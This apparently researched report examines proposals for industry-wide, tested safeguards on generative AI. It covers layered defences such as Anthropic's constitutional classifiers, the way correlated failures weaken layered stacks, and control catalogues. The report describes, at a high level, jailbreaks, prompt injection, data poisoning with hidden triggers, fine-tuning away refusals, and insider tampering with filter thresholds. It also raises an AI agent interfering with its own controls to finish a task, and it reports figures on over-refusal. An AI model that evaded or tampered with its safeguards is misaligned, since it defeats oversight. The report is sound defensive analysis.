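# Shared, tested controls for generative AI, and how to protect them from tampering

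## What the proposal says and the terms it needs

Generative AI models produce new text, images or other media resembling the material they learned from. Companies that offer these models use controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to keep the risks from an AI system within limits. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers and a rule that two employees must approve any change to that filter. A safeguard is a control that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Companies mostly choose their own controls. The proposal is that all companies offering generative AI should adopt the same controls, that testing should show those controls to work, and that someone should protect them from people or AI systems that would disable or falsify them.

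Different groups have put forward parts of this idea. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine kinds of safety practice, including model evaluations and model security. The government mandated none of them and addressed the list to "a very small number of AI organisations". An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, later adopted the goal of standardised guardrails, according to Dark Reading's *Tech Giants Agree to Standardize AI Security*.

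*The AI Imperative*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, comes closest to the whole proposal. It calls for a common framework for assessing how powerful a system is, independent validation before deployment, and the means to cut off an AI system's access once it oversteps its bounds. It argues that customers buy products for their features and seldom for their safety constraints, so companies ought to share the cost of controls. It compares these controls to seat belts, which every car must have even though nobody picks a car for them. This is a fair argument for sharing, but the comparison is less informative about testing, because a seat belt never has to cope with an opponent who studies it and tries again.

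By early December 2026 governments and companies had taken some steps in this direction, mostly without compulsion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, called for an industry-wide effort on practices and controls but said it did not want to mandate them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body. In the United States, a White House task force had agreed with the leading developers on deadlines of 31 December for partnerships with outside evaluators and 31 January 2027 for internal controls. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. On the terms he reports, a company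 could meet the January deadline with controls that differ from every other company's.

### Four claims

The proposal bundles four claims:

1. The industry should share a common set of controls.
2. Someone should test those controls and show that they work.
3. Every provider should apply them.
4. Someone should protect them against tampering.

Any one of these can fail while the other three stand.

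The case for sharing controls starts from how unequal they are now. For *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), researchers tested leading models of the time with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best and worst performers were 87 percentage points apart. The researchers conclude that robust safety is achievable with current technology but that the industry does not apply it uniformly. The gap is good evidence that practice is uneven but weaker evidence that robust safety is achievable, since a model that withstood the attacks in one study may still fall to others.

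Sharing controls also creates a risk. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe that the same techniques for getting around restrictions often apply to different kinds of models. If every company ran the same filter, an attack that got past it at one company would work at all of them. A shared requirement that lets each company build its own filter carries less of this risk than shared software.

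Testing has a theoretical limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some input exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack, however many tests it passes. Vassilev and colleagues still think testing is worthwhile, because closing off many routes can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will spend. The second claim, about testing, is therefore defensible only if it means that testing can help make attacks harder, not that it can show a control works.

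The third claim fails if the providers who matter most are out of reach. The fourth is doubtful if the company that owns a control has the strongest motive to weaken it, since a company can lock outsiders out of its systems and still change anything in them.

### Models, weights and instructions

A generative model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. In the first stage of training, the model learns general patterns from huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as examples of good answers and human ratings of the model's own replies. The model learns to refuse requests during fine-tuning. By then it may already have learned harmful information, and fine-tuning mostly makes it less likely to use that information, an effect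 that more fine-tuning can undo.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. The company running the service usually places its own instructions before it, in a system prompt that tells the model what it is for and what to avoid. Both reach the model as one stream of text, together with any document or web page it has to read. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A system prompt influences what the model does but cannot force the model to follow it.

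The company that trains a model is often not the one that sells the finished service. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as one that develops, trains and distributes models for others to build on. The Alliance's companion document, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), covers those who use such models to build applications for end users.

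For example, a company might run a public chat service using a model it rents from a model provider. The company, called the application provider, writes a system prompt and runs a filter, which is a smaller trained model that reads every message and every draft answer. The filter must block anything that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Every company, every model, every country

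People who call for universal controls may mean any of three things.

The proposal may mean every company, but few existing schemes go that far. The UK government wrote its 2023 list for developers of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, and said that lower-risk organisations need not consider the full range of measures. The White House deadlines also concern frontier developers. Both might cover the firm that supplies our chat service's model but not the chat service itself. Whether anyone is responsible for the filter would then depend on how the rule divides the work between the two companies.

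The proposal may be meant to cover every model. A company can sign up to a common standard and apply it to its main product, but not to an older model, an internal one or an open-weight release. Open-weight models are the hardest of these to protect. Trust and safety experts who took part in the study *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) warned that safety mechanisms can be less effective once an attacker has the weights, even as closed models improve. If a chat service ran on an open-weight model, an attacker could download the same model and run it without any filter.

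"Universal" may also mean that the controls apply in every country. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September 2026. The call places no duty on any provider, whether or not its country joined the call. This form of universality is the furthest from being met, and national law alone cannot achieve it.

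### What "tested" can mean

A statement that a company has tested its filter is equally vague. At its weakest, it means only that someone checked that the filter is present. For example, FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a control for input filters. One requirement is that the system must block or clean any input in which validation detects malicious patterns. An assessor can confirm this from the configuration and a few examples. Read alone, though, this requirement applies only after detection, so a filter that detected nothing would never breach it.

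A stronger reading is that the filter works as designed. To check this, a tester sends it a fixed list of requests that it should block and counts the failures. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the control.

The strongest reading is that the filter holds against a determined opponent. Showing this takes an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the filter and adjusts to it. Requests can succeed far more often in a hostile test than in a routine one. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, 33.8% of direct requests succeeded, compared with 86.0% under a known attack that disguised the intent. That attack was already published, and an opponent who tailored the attack to each model might have done better still.

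Vassilev and colleagues argue that those who propose a defence should also try to break it, since its worth depends on how well it withstands attacks nobody has yet foreseen. This work is slow and difficult, so it often goes undone, and defences that looked very powerful soon turn out to be fragile. Vassilev and colleagues add that existing evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a related point in an essay calling for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

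*General controls*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, contrasts control-focused standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, with outcome-based rules such as the EU AI Act. OWASP advises that under outcome-based rules, an organisation needs a way to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so listing its controls is not enough.

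### Bypass and tampering

Someone who wants forbidden help from the chat service can bypass its filter or tamper with it. Bypass means getting a harmful result past a control without changing the control. Tampering means changing, disabling or falsifying the control, its test or its records. A better filter helps against bypass, while guarding against tampering requires limits on who can change the filter and records that reveal any change. Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. It can help show that the filter in use is the one the testers examined, but it does not make the filter more effective.

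The NIST taxonomy supplies the technical classes. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), NIST's project to adapt its general security controls to AI, lists the taxonomy as a directly related publication. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, corrupting its output, extracting private information, or enabling misuse by defeating the owner's restrictions. They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls, a division close to the distinction between bypass and tampering.

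| What the attacker controls | Main attack classes | Bypass or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the model | Direct prompting, including jailbreaks, which aim to defeat restrictions on output | Bypass |
| Documents or web pages the model will read | Indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in that material | Bypass |
| Part of the training data | Data poisoning, which can plant a hidden trigger | Tampering |
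| The weights | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that removes refusals | Tampering |

The last column is an addition to the taxonomy, which counts both jailbreaks and the removal of refusals by fine-tuning as misuse. Other lists separate the two. OWASP's *Input threats* covers attacks through crafted inputs to a deployed system, and Google's list of controls names prompt injection, tampering with a model's source, and tampering with its deployment as separate risks. The system prompt can be attacked in both ways, since a user can bypass it by persuading the model to disregard it and an employee can tamper with it by editing the stored text.

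Tampering has five possible targets: the control, the model, the test, the audit record and the standard. OWASP's inventory of assets to protect covers most of them, since it includes system prompts, model parameters, test data and documentation. The NIST taxonomy is narrower. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity and has no class for a forged audit or a standard that an interested party has weakened.

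All of this can happen to the chat service. A user could bypass the filter by wording a request so that neither the filter nor the model detects its purpose. An engineer could alter the filter by raising the score at which it blocks a message, and every inventory would still list it as installed. The company could test it badly, using questions its developers had already seen, when a held-out test (one kept secret from them) would have exposed the weakness. An auditor could certify it falsely by signing a report on a version the company no longer runs. If the company had a seat on the committee that writes the standard, it could press for wording that its filter already satisfied.

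### Who might attack a control

Outside users are the most numerous adversaries and have the least access. They can only send messages, so they can only attempt bypass, and many who do are just curious. Criminals start with the same access but have more money and patience, and they may also try to steal accounts or break into the provider's systems.

States can do all of that on a larger scale, and the weights are an obvious target. The UK government warned in 2023 that thieves might steal a model before its developer had applied important safeguards. They would then be able to use the model without having to get past the chat service's filter.

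Insiders can tamper with the system without breaking in, since an employee who maintains the filter can already change it and one who works on training can reach the weights. Vassilev and colleagues discuss research on hidden triggers that are mathematically undetectable once planted in a model. They write that if such triggers prove practical, preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain becomes more important, because inspection afterwards would find nothing.

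Companies with a commercial interest are easy to overlook because their actions may not look like an attack. A provider close to a launch has reason to prefer a lenient test, and a large firm may favour a standard that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Palo Alto Networks' remark that customers do not pay for safety constraints helps explain the motive. The remark also applies to firms that sell controls, which gain when a standard requires their kind of product.

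The remaining adversary is the AI system itself. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may work on the same computers that hold its filter, its test results or its logs. An outsider can hijack it with planted instructions, a case the NIST taxonomy covers. The agent might also interfere with a control unprompted, because the control prevents it from completing a task. The taxonomy has no natural place for that case, since it is built around an attacker who manipulates the system. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. A filter on a public chat service gives no protection at that stage, because the public does not yet have access to the model.

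## The layers that stop a generative model from doing harm

The chat service in our example relies on one filter, but providers can place several safeguards in a row so that one catches what another misses, a practice called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with filters on input and output.

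Suppose a user asks the chat service for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Seven kinds of safeguard can affect what happens, and two are already inside the model when the request arrives.

### Inside the model

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. The developer screens the documents collected for training, drops those that explain how to do something dangerous, and trains the model on the rest. If this works, the model can't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, because it never learned. The developer screens the data only once, but the model may also lose knowledge that a biology student could use. Filtering fails when the screen misses a document or when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. Adding another training-time defence can reduce the second weakness. In the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), this combination made models resistant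 to attacks that work through examples in the prompt, with little change in their other abilities.

Refusal training comes next. The model reads the whole conversation and either answers or refuses, with no separate decision that anyone could inspect or log. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) gave an older Meta model, Llama-2-7b-chat, 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. It refused half of them before they had added any other safeguard.

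Refusal training also fails under attack. Nearly all leading developers now train their models on examples of attacks, but the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

### Filters on the message and the answer

An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers it. It scores how likely the message is to be harmful, and the service blocks messages that score above a threshold set by the company. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages. The company has to pay to run the classifier on every message. The classifier fails when a harmful request looks harmless.

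An output classifier does the same for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. This classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score gets too high. The user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked, but may see the start of one that the classifier later stops.

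An output classifier can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the question. Even when the classifier works, the control can fail because of the software around it. During testing, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemistry, the rules allow explaining a high-school topic but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write questions and answers in each category. They translated and reworded these, added simulated attacks, and trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, developers rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

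The 2025 paper's best-known figures come from two different versions of the system. Human testers attacked a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. None of the 113 reports they received got all ten test questions answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be sold as a product. The low overhead figures come from a later version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks, including some unlike anything in its training data.

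Further attacks on the first design led to the 2026 successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers sent 695,000 queries to a system of the earlier type and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to judging the message and the answer separately.

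The successor therefore judges them together. Doing this for every conversation with a single classifier needed 50% more computing than the earlier filters, so Cunningham and colleagues first run a lighter check, a linear probe that applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block.

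| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Testing | About 4,700 hours by people (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400) | Automated attacks | About 1,700 hours by people |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts; no universal jailbreak |
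| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing | More than the later version | 23.7% | About 1% |

The successor is clearly cheaper to run, but how much stronger it is is harder to judge. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found in the earlier design, there would have been between three and four, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck. Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest attackers. They found no method that fully unlocked an intermediate version of the successor, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% from the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but the system of the earlier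 type that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

The case of a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, shows how long such a test result can last. Before its launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. But on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a newly discovered bypass, but argued that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that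 other public models could also find.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that stops that technique in over 99% of cases. So a company can fix a known weakness within weeks, but the 99% figure applies only to that technique.

### Who is asking

Account and identity checks screen the user rather than the text. The user submits a government photo ID and usually a live selfie, a checking service compares them, and the user gets access, another try or a refusal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists several occasions for a check, including the use of certain capabilities and routine "platform integrity checks". An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents. A company spokesperson gave a narrower description in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require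 government ID for some users* (2026), saying that the policy in force from 8 July would affect a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. It's hard to tell from these two descriptions how many people will face a check.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required ID from developer organisations that want its most advanced models, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Each ID can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to return under a new name after losing an account. In January 2026, OpenAI added a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor, partly from when and how the person uses the service. By June, some users were seeing requests for ID.

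These checks reduce users' privacy and inconvenience them. Anthropic accepts only original physical documents, so someone who has none can't pass. The checks don't stop anyone who has a genuine passport and no record of misuse, or who uses somebody else's passport. They also cover only the provider's own customers. The supplier of our chat service's model can verify the company that runs the service, but only that company can verify the person asking about the pathogen. None of these accounts includes a figure for how much misuse the checks prevent, so this layer has the least evidence behind it.

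### What an agent may do

If the chat service lets its model search the web or send email, the model can take bad actions as well as give bad answers. Google's *Controls* recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions its task needs, asking the user to approve any action that changes their data or acts on their behalf, and logging what the agent does. When the model proposes an action, the software carries it out, refuses it or asks a person.

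Permissions have an advantage over text filters, since an agent without email access can't send an email, whatever an attacker persuades it to write. But restricting permissions makes the agent less useful, and users who see too many approval requests may lose patience and stop reading them. Permissions also can't stop a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take.

Some companies therefore check each action as well. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and 52.9% in a collection from fields they weren't written for.

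### After the answer

Monitoring starts with stored conversations and outside reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, and says warnings may also come from employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether something counts as an incident and how serious it is. They may then close an account, repair a safeguard or notify the authorities. This work takes staff time and requires the company to keep and sometimes read what its users write.

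Monitoring may catch the person asking about the pathogen only after they have the answer. However, it can connect requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI thinks it may be better suited to harms such as influence campaigns than testing before release is, but the framework gives no results showing how often monitoring succeeds.

### How much the layers add up to

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for layers, which is that if they fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of each layer's chance of missing it. Three such layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

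If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%, and two of them add cost without stopping any more attacks. Testing each layer separately would give the same scores in both cases, even though the second stack lets through a hundred times as many attacks.

Most real stacks should fall somewhere between. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula:

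share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally good layers always fail together. If two layers each miss 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0, about 4.9% when ρ is 0.43, and 10% when ρ is 1. Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of AI models judging the same agent actions, using the stricter of two ways of counting a miss.

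Yang's measurements suggest that layers of different kinds fail almost independently, at least when nobody is attacking them. The 174 rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one AI judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their classifiers, where the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

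A layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the larger set caught nothing new once three AI judges were also in place. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught a few that three judges had let through. An industry standard that set a separate pass mark for each layer could therefore lead companies to buy the same protection twice.

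Combined safeguards do worse under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small older model they chose because it is easy to attack, and ran automated attacks that adjusted to the defences. One safeguard, a separate model that classified prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Without it, attacks on the other six together succeeded 57% of the time. Testing the six separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed had given an estimate of 47%. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as that estimate implied. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tried did better than the stronger of the two alone.

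With the separate classifier back in place, attacks on all seven layers succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the classifier alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, while the classifier alone refused 26%, so the six extra layers blocked many useful answers without measurably improving safety against this attacker. They might have helped more against a different attacker, since a second type of attack got past the classifier alone 19% of the time.

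Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute much of the shared failure to the requests themselves, because some were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. That share fell by about half on a model with stronger refusal training, and neither model resembles a leading system of late 2026. Still, the evidence doesn't support multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates to estimate how often a determined attacker would get past all of them. To measure that, a provider has to attack the whole stack.

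### Which providers can run which layers

Some safeguards need access to the model's training or internal workings. Others only need the messages to pass through the provider's own software.

| Safeguard | Who can run it | Still there in a downloaded copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The developer | Yes |
| Refusal training | The developer, or anyone able to fine-tune the model | Yes, until someone removes it by fine-tuning |
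| Input and output classifiers | Any provider | No |
| Probe inside the model | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Account and identity checks | Any provider, for its own customers | No |
| Limits on an agent | Whoever connects the tools | No |
| Monitoring | Any provider, for its own traffic | No |

Google divides responsibility similarly. It assigns the cleaning of training data to companies that create models, and limits on agents only to companies that use those models. Both are responsible for filtering inputs and outputs.

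Our chat service rents its model. It can run both classifiers, the account checks, the limits on tools and the monitoring without its supplier's help, but the other two safeguards depend on what the supplier did in training. It would also pay more for its filters. The successor to Constitutional Classifiers needs little computing because of the probe, which reads numbers that a company renting a model normally never sees. The version that Cunningham and colleagues built without a probe used about eight times as much computing. The chat service could therefore meet a rule requiring every provider to filter messages and answers, but it could meet a rule requiring Anthropic's design only if the supplier ran the probe on its behalf.

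## Writing one list of controls for the whole industry

The wording of a control affects who can comply with it and determines what an assessor can check. Organisations that want many companies to use the same controls publish them in a control catalogue, a list that gives each control's wording, who must apply it and what evidence shows it is in place.

### From a risk to a control that can be checked

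A control starts from a risk, such as a user of the chat service getting serious help with a biological weapon. Its objective describes what the control should achieve, and its wording makes that a duty for a named party. Many controls also have parameters, which are blanks to be filled in with a number or a time interval.

SP 800-53, the general security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, uses many parameters. For example, one control requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. In an outline that adapts the catalogue to AI, NIST (2026) suggests scanning "at system deployment", after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that the organisation bases on its own risk assessment. The outline also links each control to the attacks it should counter.

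An entry for the chat service's filter might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user gets detailed help with making a biological weapon |
| Objective | No such help reaches users, including users who disguise their purpose |
| Wording | The provider must check every message and draft answer, and block any that score above the threshold |
| Required result | In an adaptive test, at most 1% of attempts get detailed help; the filter blocks at most 0.5% of harmless messages |
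| Responsible party | The application provider runs and tests the filter; the model provider shares its own test results |
| Parameters | The threshold, both limits and the time between tests |
| Evidence | Current settings, a test report naming the version tested, and a log of later changes |

Without the required result, a company could satisfy the entry by setting the threshold so high that the filter blocked almost nothing. The limit on blocking harmless messages matters too, because otherwise the company could pass by blocking every question about biology.

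It also matters who chooses the numbers. FINOS's *Quality Control and Red Teaming* is a published control with most of these parts, including a list of threats and two firm requirements. A new model must go through a formal review and red teaming (a simulated attack by testers) before deployment. If the review finds a problem that exceeds "the organization's risk tolerance", the company must fix it first. A company that tolerates more risk can therefore comply while releasing a model that a stricter company would have to hold back.

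### The main catalogues

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay selects controls from the general catalogue, modifies or supplements them for a particular technology, and can set their parameters. Overlays suit organisations that already use SP 800-53. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

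NIST has not published the overlay for generative AI. In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed it as a proposed use case. The only overlay text available was the January outline for predictive AI, which covers systems such as those that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027.

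The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, is further along. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a set of 247 controls in 18 domains, with 320 assessment questions. Thirteen of the controls are in a domain for protecting models. The Alliance gives separate guidance to five kinds of organisation, including model providers, application providers and their customers. This helps in our example because the chat service and its supplier can each look up their own duties.

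ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI work. Bregkou reports that it fully covers 145 of the Matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits five. ISO/IEC 42001 sets high-level objectives, while the Matrix describes how to carry them out, so this overlap does not make the two interchangeable. The organisation that publishes the Matrix also produced the comparison.

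ETSI, a European standards body, built its AI security standard on the British government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first published the standard as a technical specification in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that this version had 13 principles, which expanded into 72 items that a company could track. The full standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

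China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, covers services offered to the public in China. It focuses more than the others on what a model writes. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

| Catalogue | Scope | Status in early December 2026 | Degree of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
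| NIST overlays | Security of AI systems, by type of system | Outline for predictive AI only | Individual controls, some with suggested parameters |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Security and governance of AI, by role | Published, voluntary | 247 controls and 320 questions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Governance of AI within an organisation | Published, voluntary | High-level objectives |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Cybersecurity of AI, by role | European standard | 13 principles with numbered provisions, no numerical pass marks |
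| China's basic requirements | Training data, models and content of public services | National standard | Numerical pass marks |

These would be hard to combine into one list, despite their overlap, because they address different dangers. ETSI's standard protects an AI system from attackers. None of its provisions requires a service to refuse help with a biological weapon, so the chat service could meet all of them without the filter. The Chinese requirements do cover harmful answers, but their first category is content that violates "core socialist values". Providers in other countries would probably not accept that in a common standard, and governments may disagree about other categories too.

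### One control in four catalogues

Most catalogues include some form of protection against unauthorised changes to a model. Suppose an engineer at the chat service raises the filter's threshold without permission, so that it blocks less. Would the controls in these catalogues prevent this, or at least ensure that somebody notices?

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It says companies shall control access to their models, track and authenticate versions, separate development environments from the rest of their systems, and publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they pass to others. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The chat service can use it to check that the model it received is the one its supplier released, but the hash won't show whether someone has changed a setting inside the chat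 service.

The engineer's change is closest to another provision, in which ETSI only recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and other configuration. ETSI does require a general audit trail covering models, data and prompts, but a company could keep one without recording every change to a threshold.

NIST's outline comes closer to addressing the problem. It extends the baseline configuration, an organisation's record of its approved set-up, to include a model's settings. NIST also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and asks organisations to analyse the impact of changes. Its list of proposed additions includes controls on approving changes, restricting who can make them and checking the integrity of software. SP 800-53 already contains all three in general form, but the outline has no AI-specific guidance for them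 yet.

FINOS lists model tampering among the threats that its red-teaming control addresses. But the control requires testing when a company considers deploying a new model. Changing the threshold of an existing filter doesn't involve a new model, so the control wouldn't require anyone to repeat the test.

The model security domain of the AI Controls Matrix covers unauthorised access to models and the protection of weights. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the matrix's audit controls call for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. Someone has to decide whether a change is significant, and the engineer who made this change has no reason to report it as significant.

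All four would make an unauthorised change harder in a company that followed them carefully. But they mostly require procedures, and a company can have a procedure for approving changes that its engineers work around. A rule based on results would require the filter to pass the same test after every change to its settings. That would expose the altered threshold even if the engineer did not report it, provided an independent system detected the change and triggered the test.

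### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard covers how an organisation manages its work, such as how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews decisions. A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve in a specified test. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so two companies could both be certified to it while one's filter missed 5% of attacks and the other's missed 60%. Customers can't use the certificate to compare the filters, because it concerns how the companies manage AI.

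China's 2024 requirements are an example of a performance standard. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. The scores are easy to compare across companies, but each provider assembles its own question bank, so two companies with the same score may have passed tests of different difficulty. A fixed set of questions also gives little information about how the model would handle an attacker who adapts.

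Some rules sound like performance standards but include no measure of performance. ETSI requires companies to design their systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Probably no generative model meets this requirement if it is read literally, since skilled attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models. An assessor will have to read it as a duty to take reasonable precautions, which makes it a process requirement.

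One good reason most texts are still of the process kind is that nobody has agreed how to measure the results. A standards body can't sensibly require a 1% attack success rate until testers agree on what counts as an attempt and a success. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association in 2024, noted that NIST had acknowledged gaps in measurement science and a lack of technical standards in its draft guidance on misuse. They wanted the agency to label recommendations that depended on future research as "aspirational". Two years later an international network of government testing institutes completed its first best practice guidance on evaluating AI, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute.

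The technology also changes faster than the standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that AI risk management standards predate general-purpose AI, and that their publishers update them less often than developers update their own safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator. These frameworks can keep up with new models more easily, but each company writes its own. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's director said that people shouldn't expect mature standards for current AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology, Hersey reported in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (2025).

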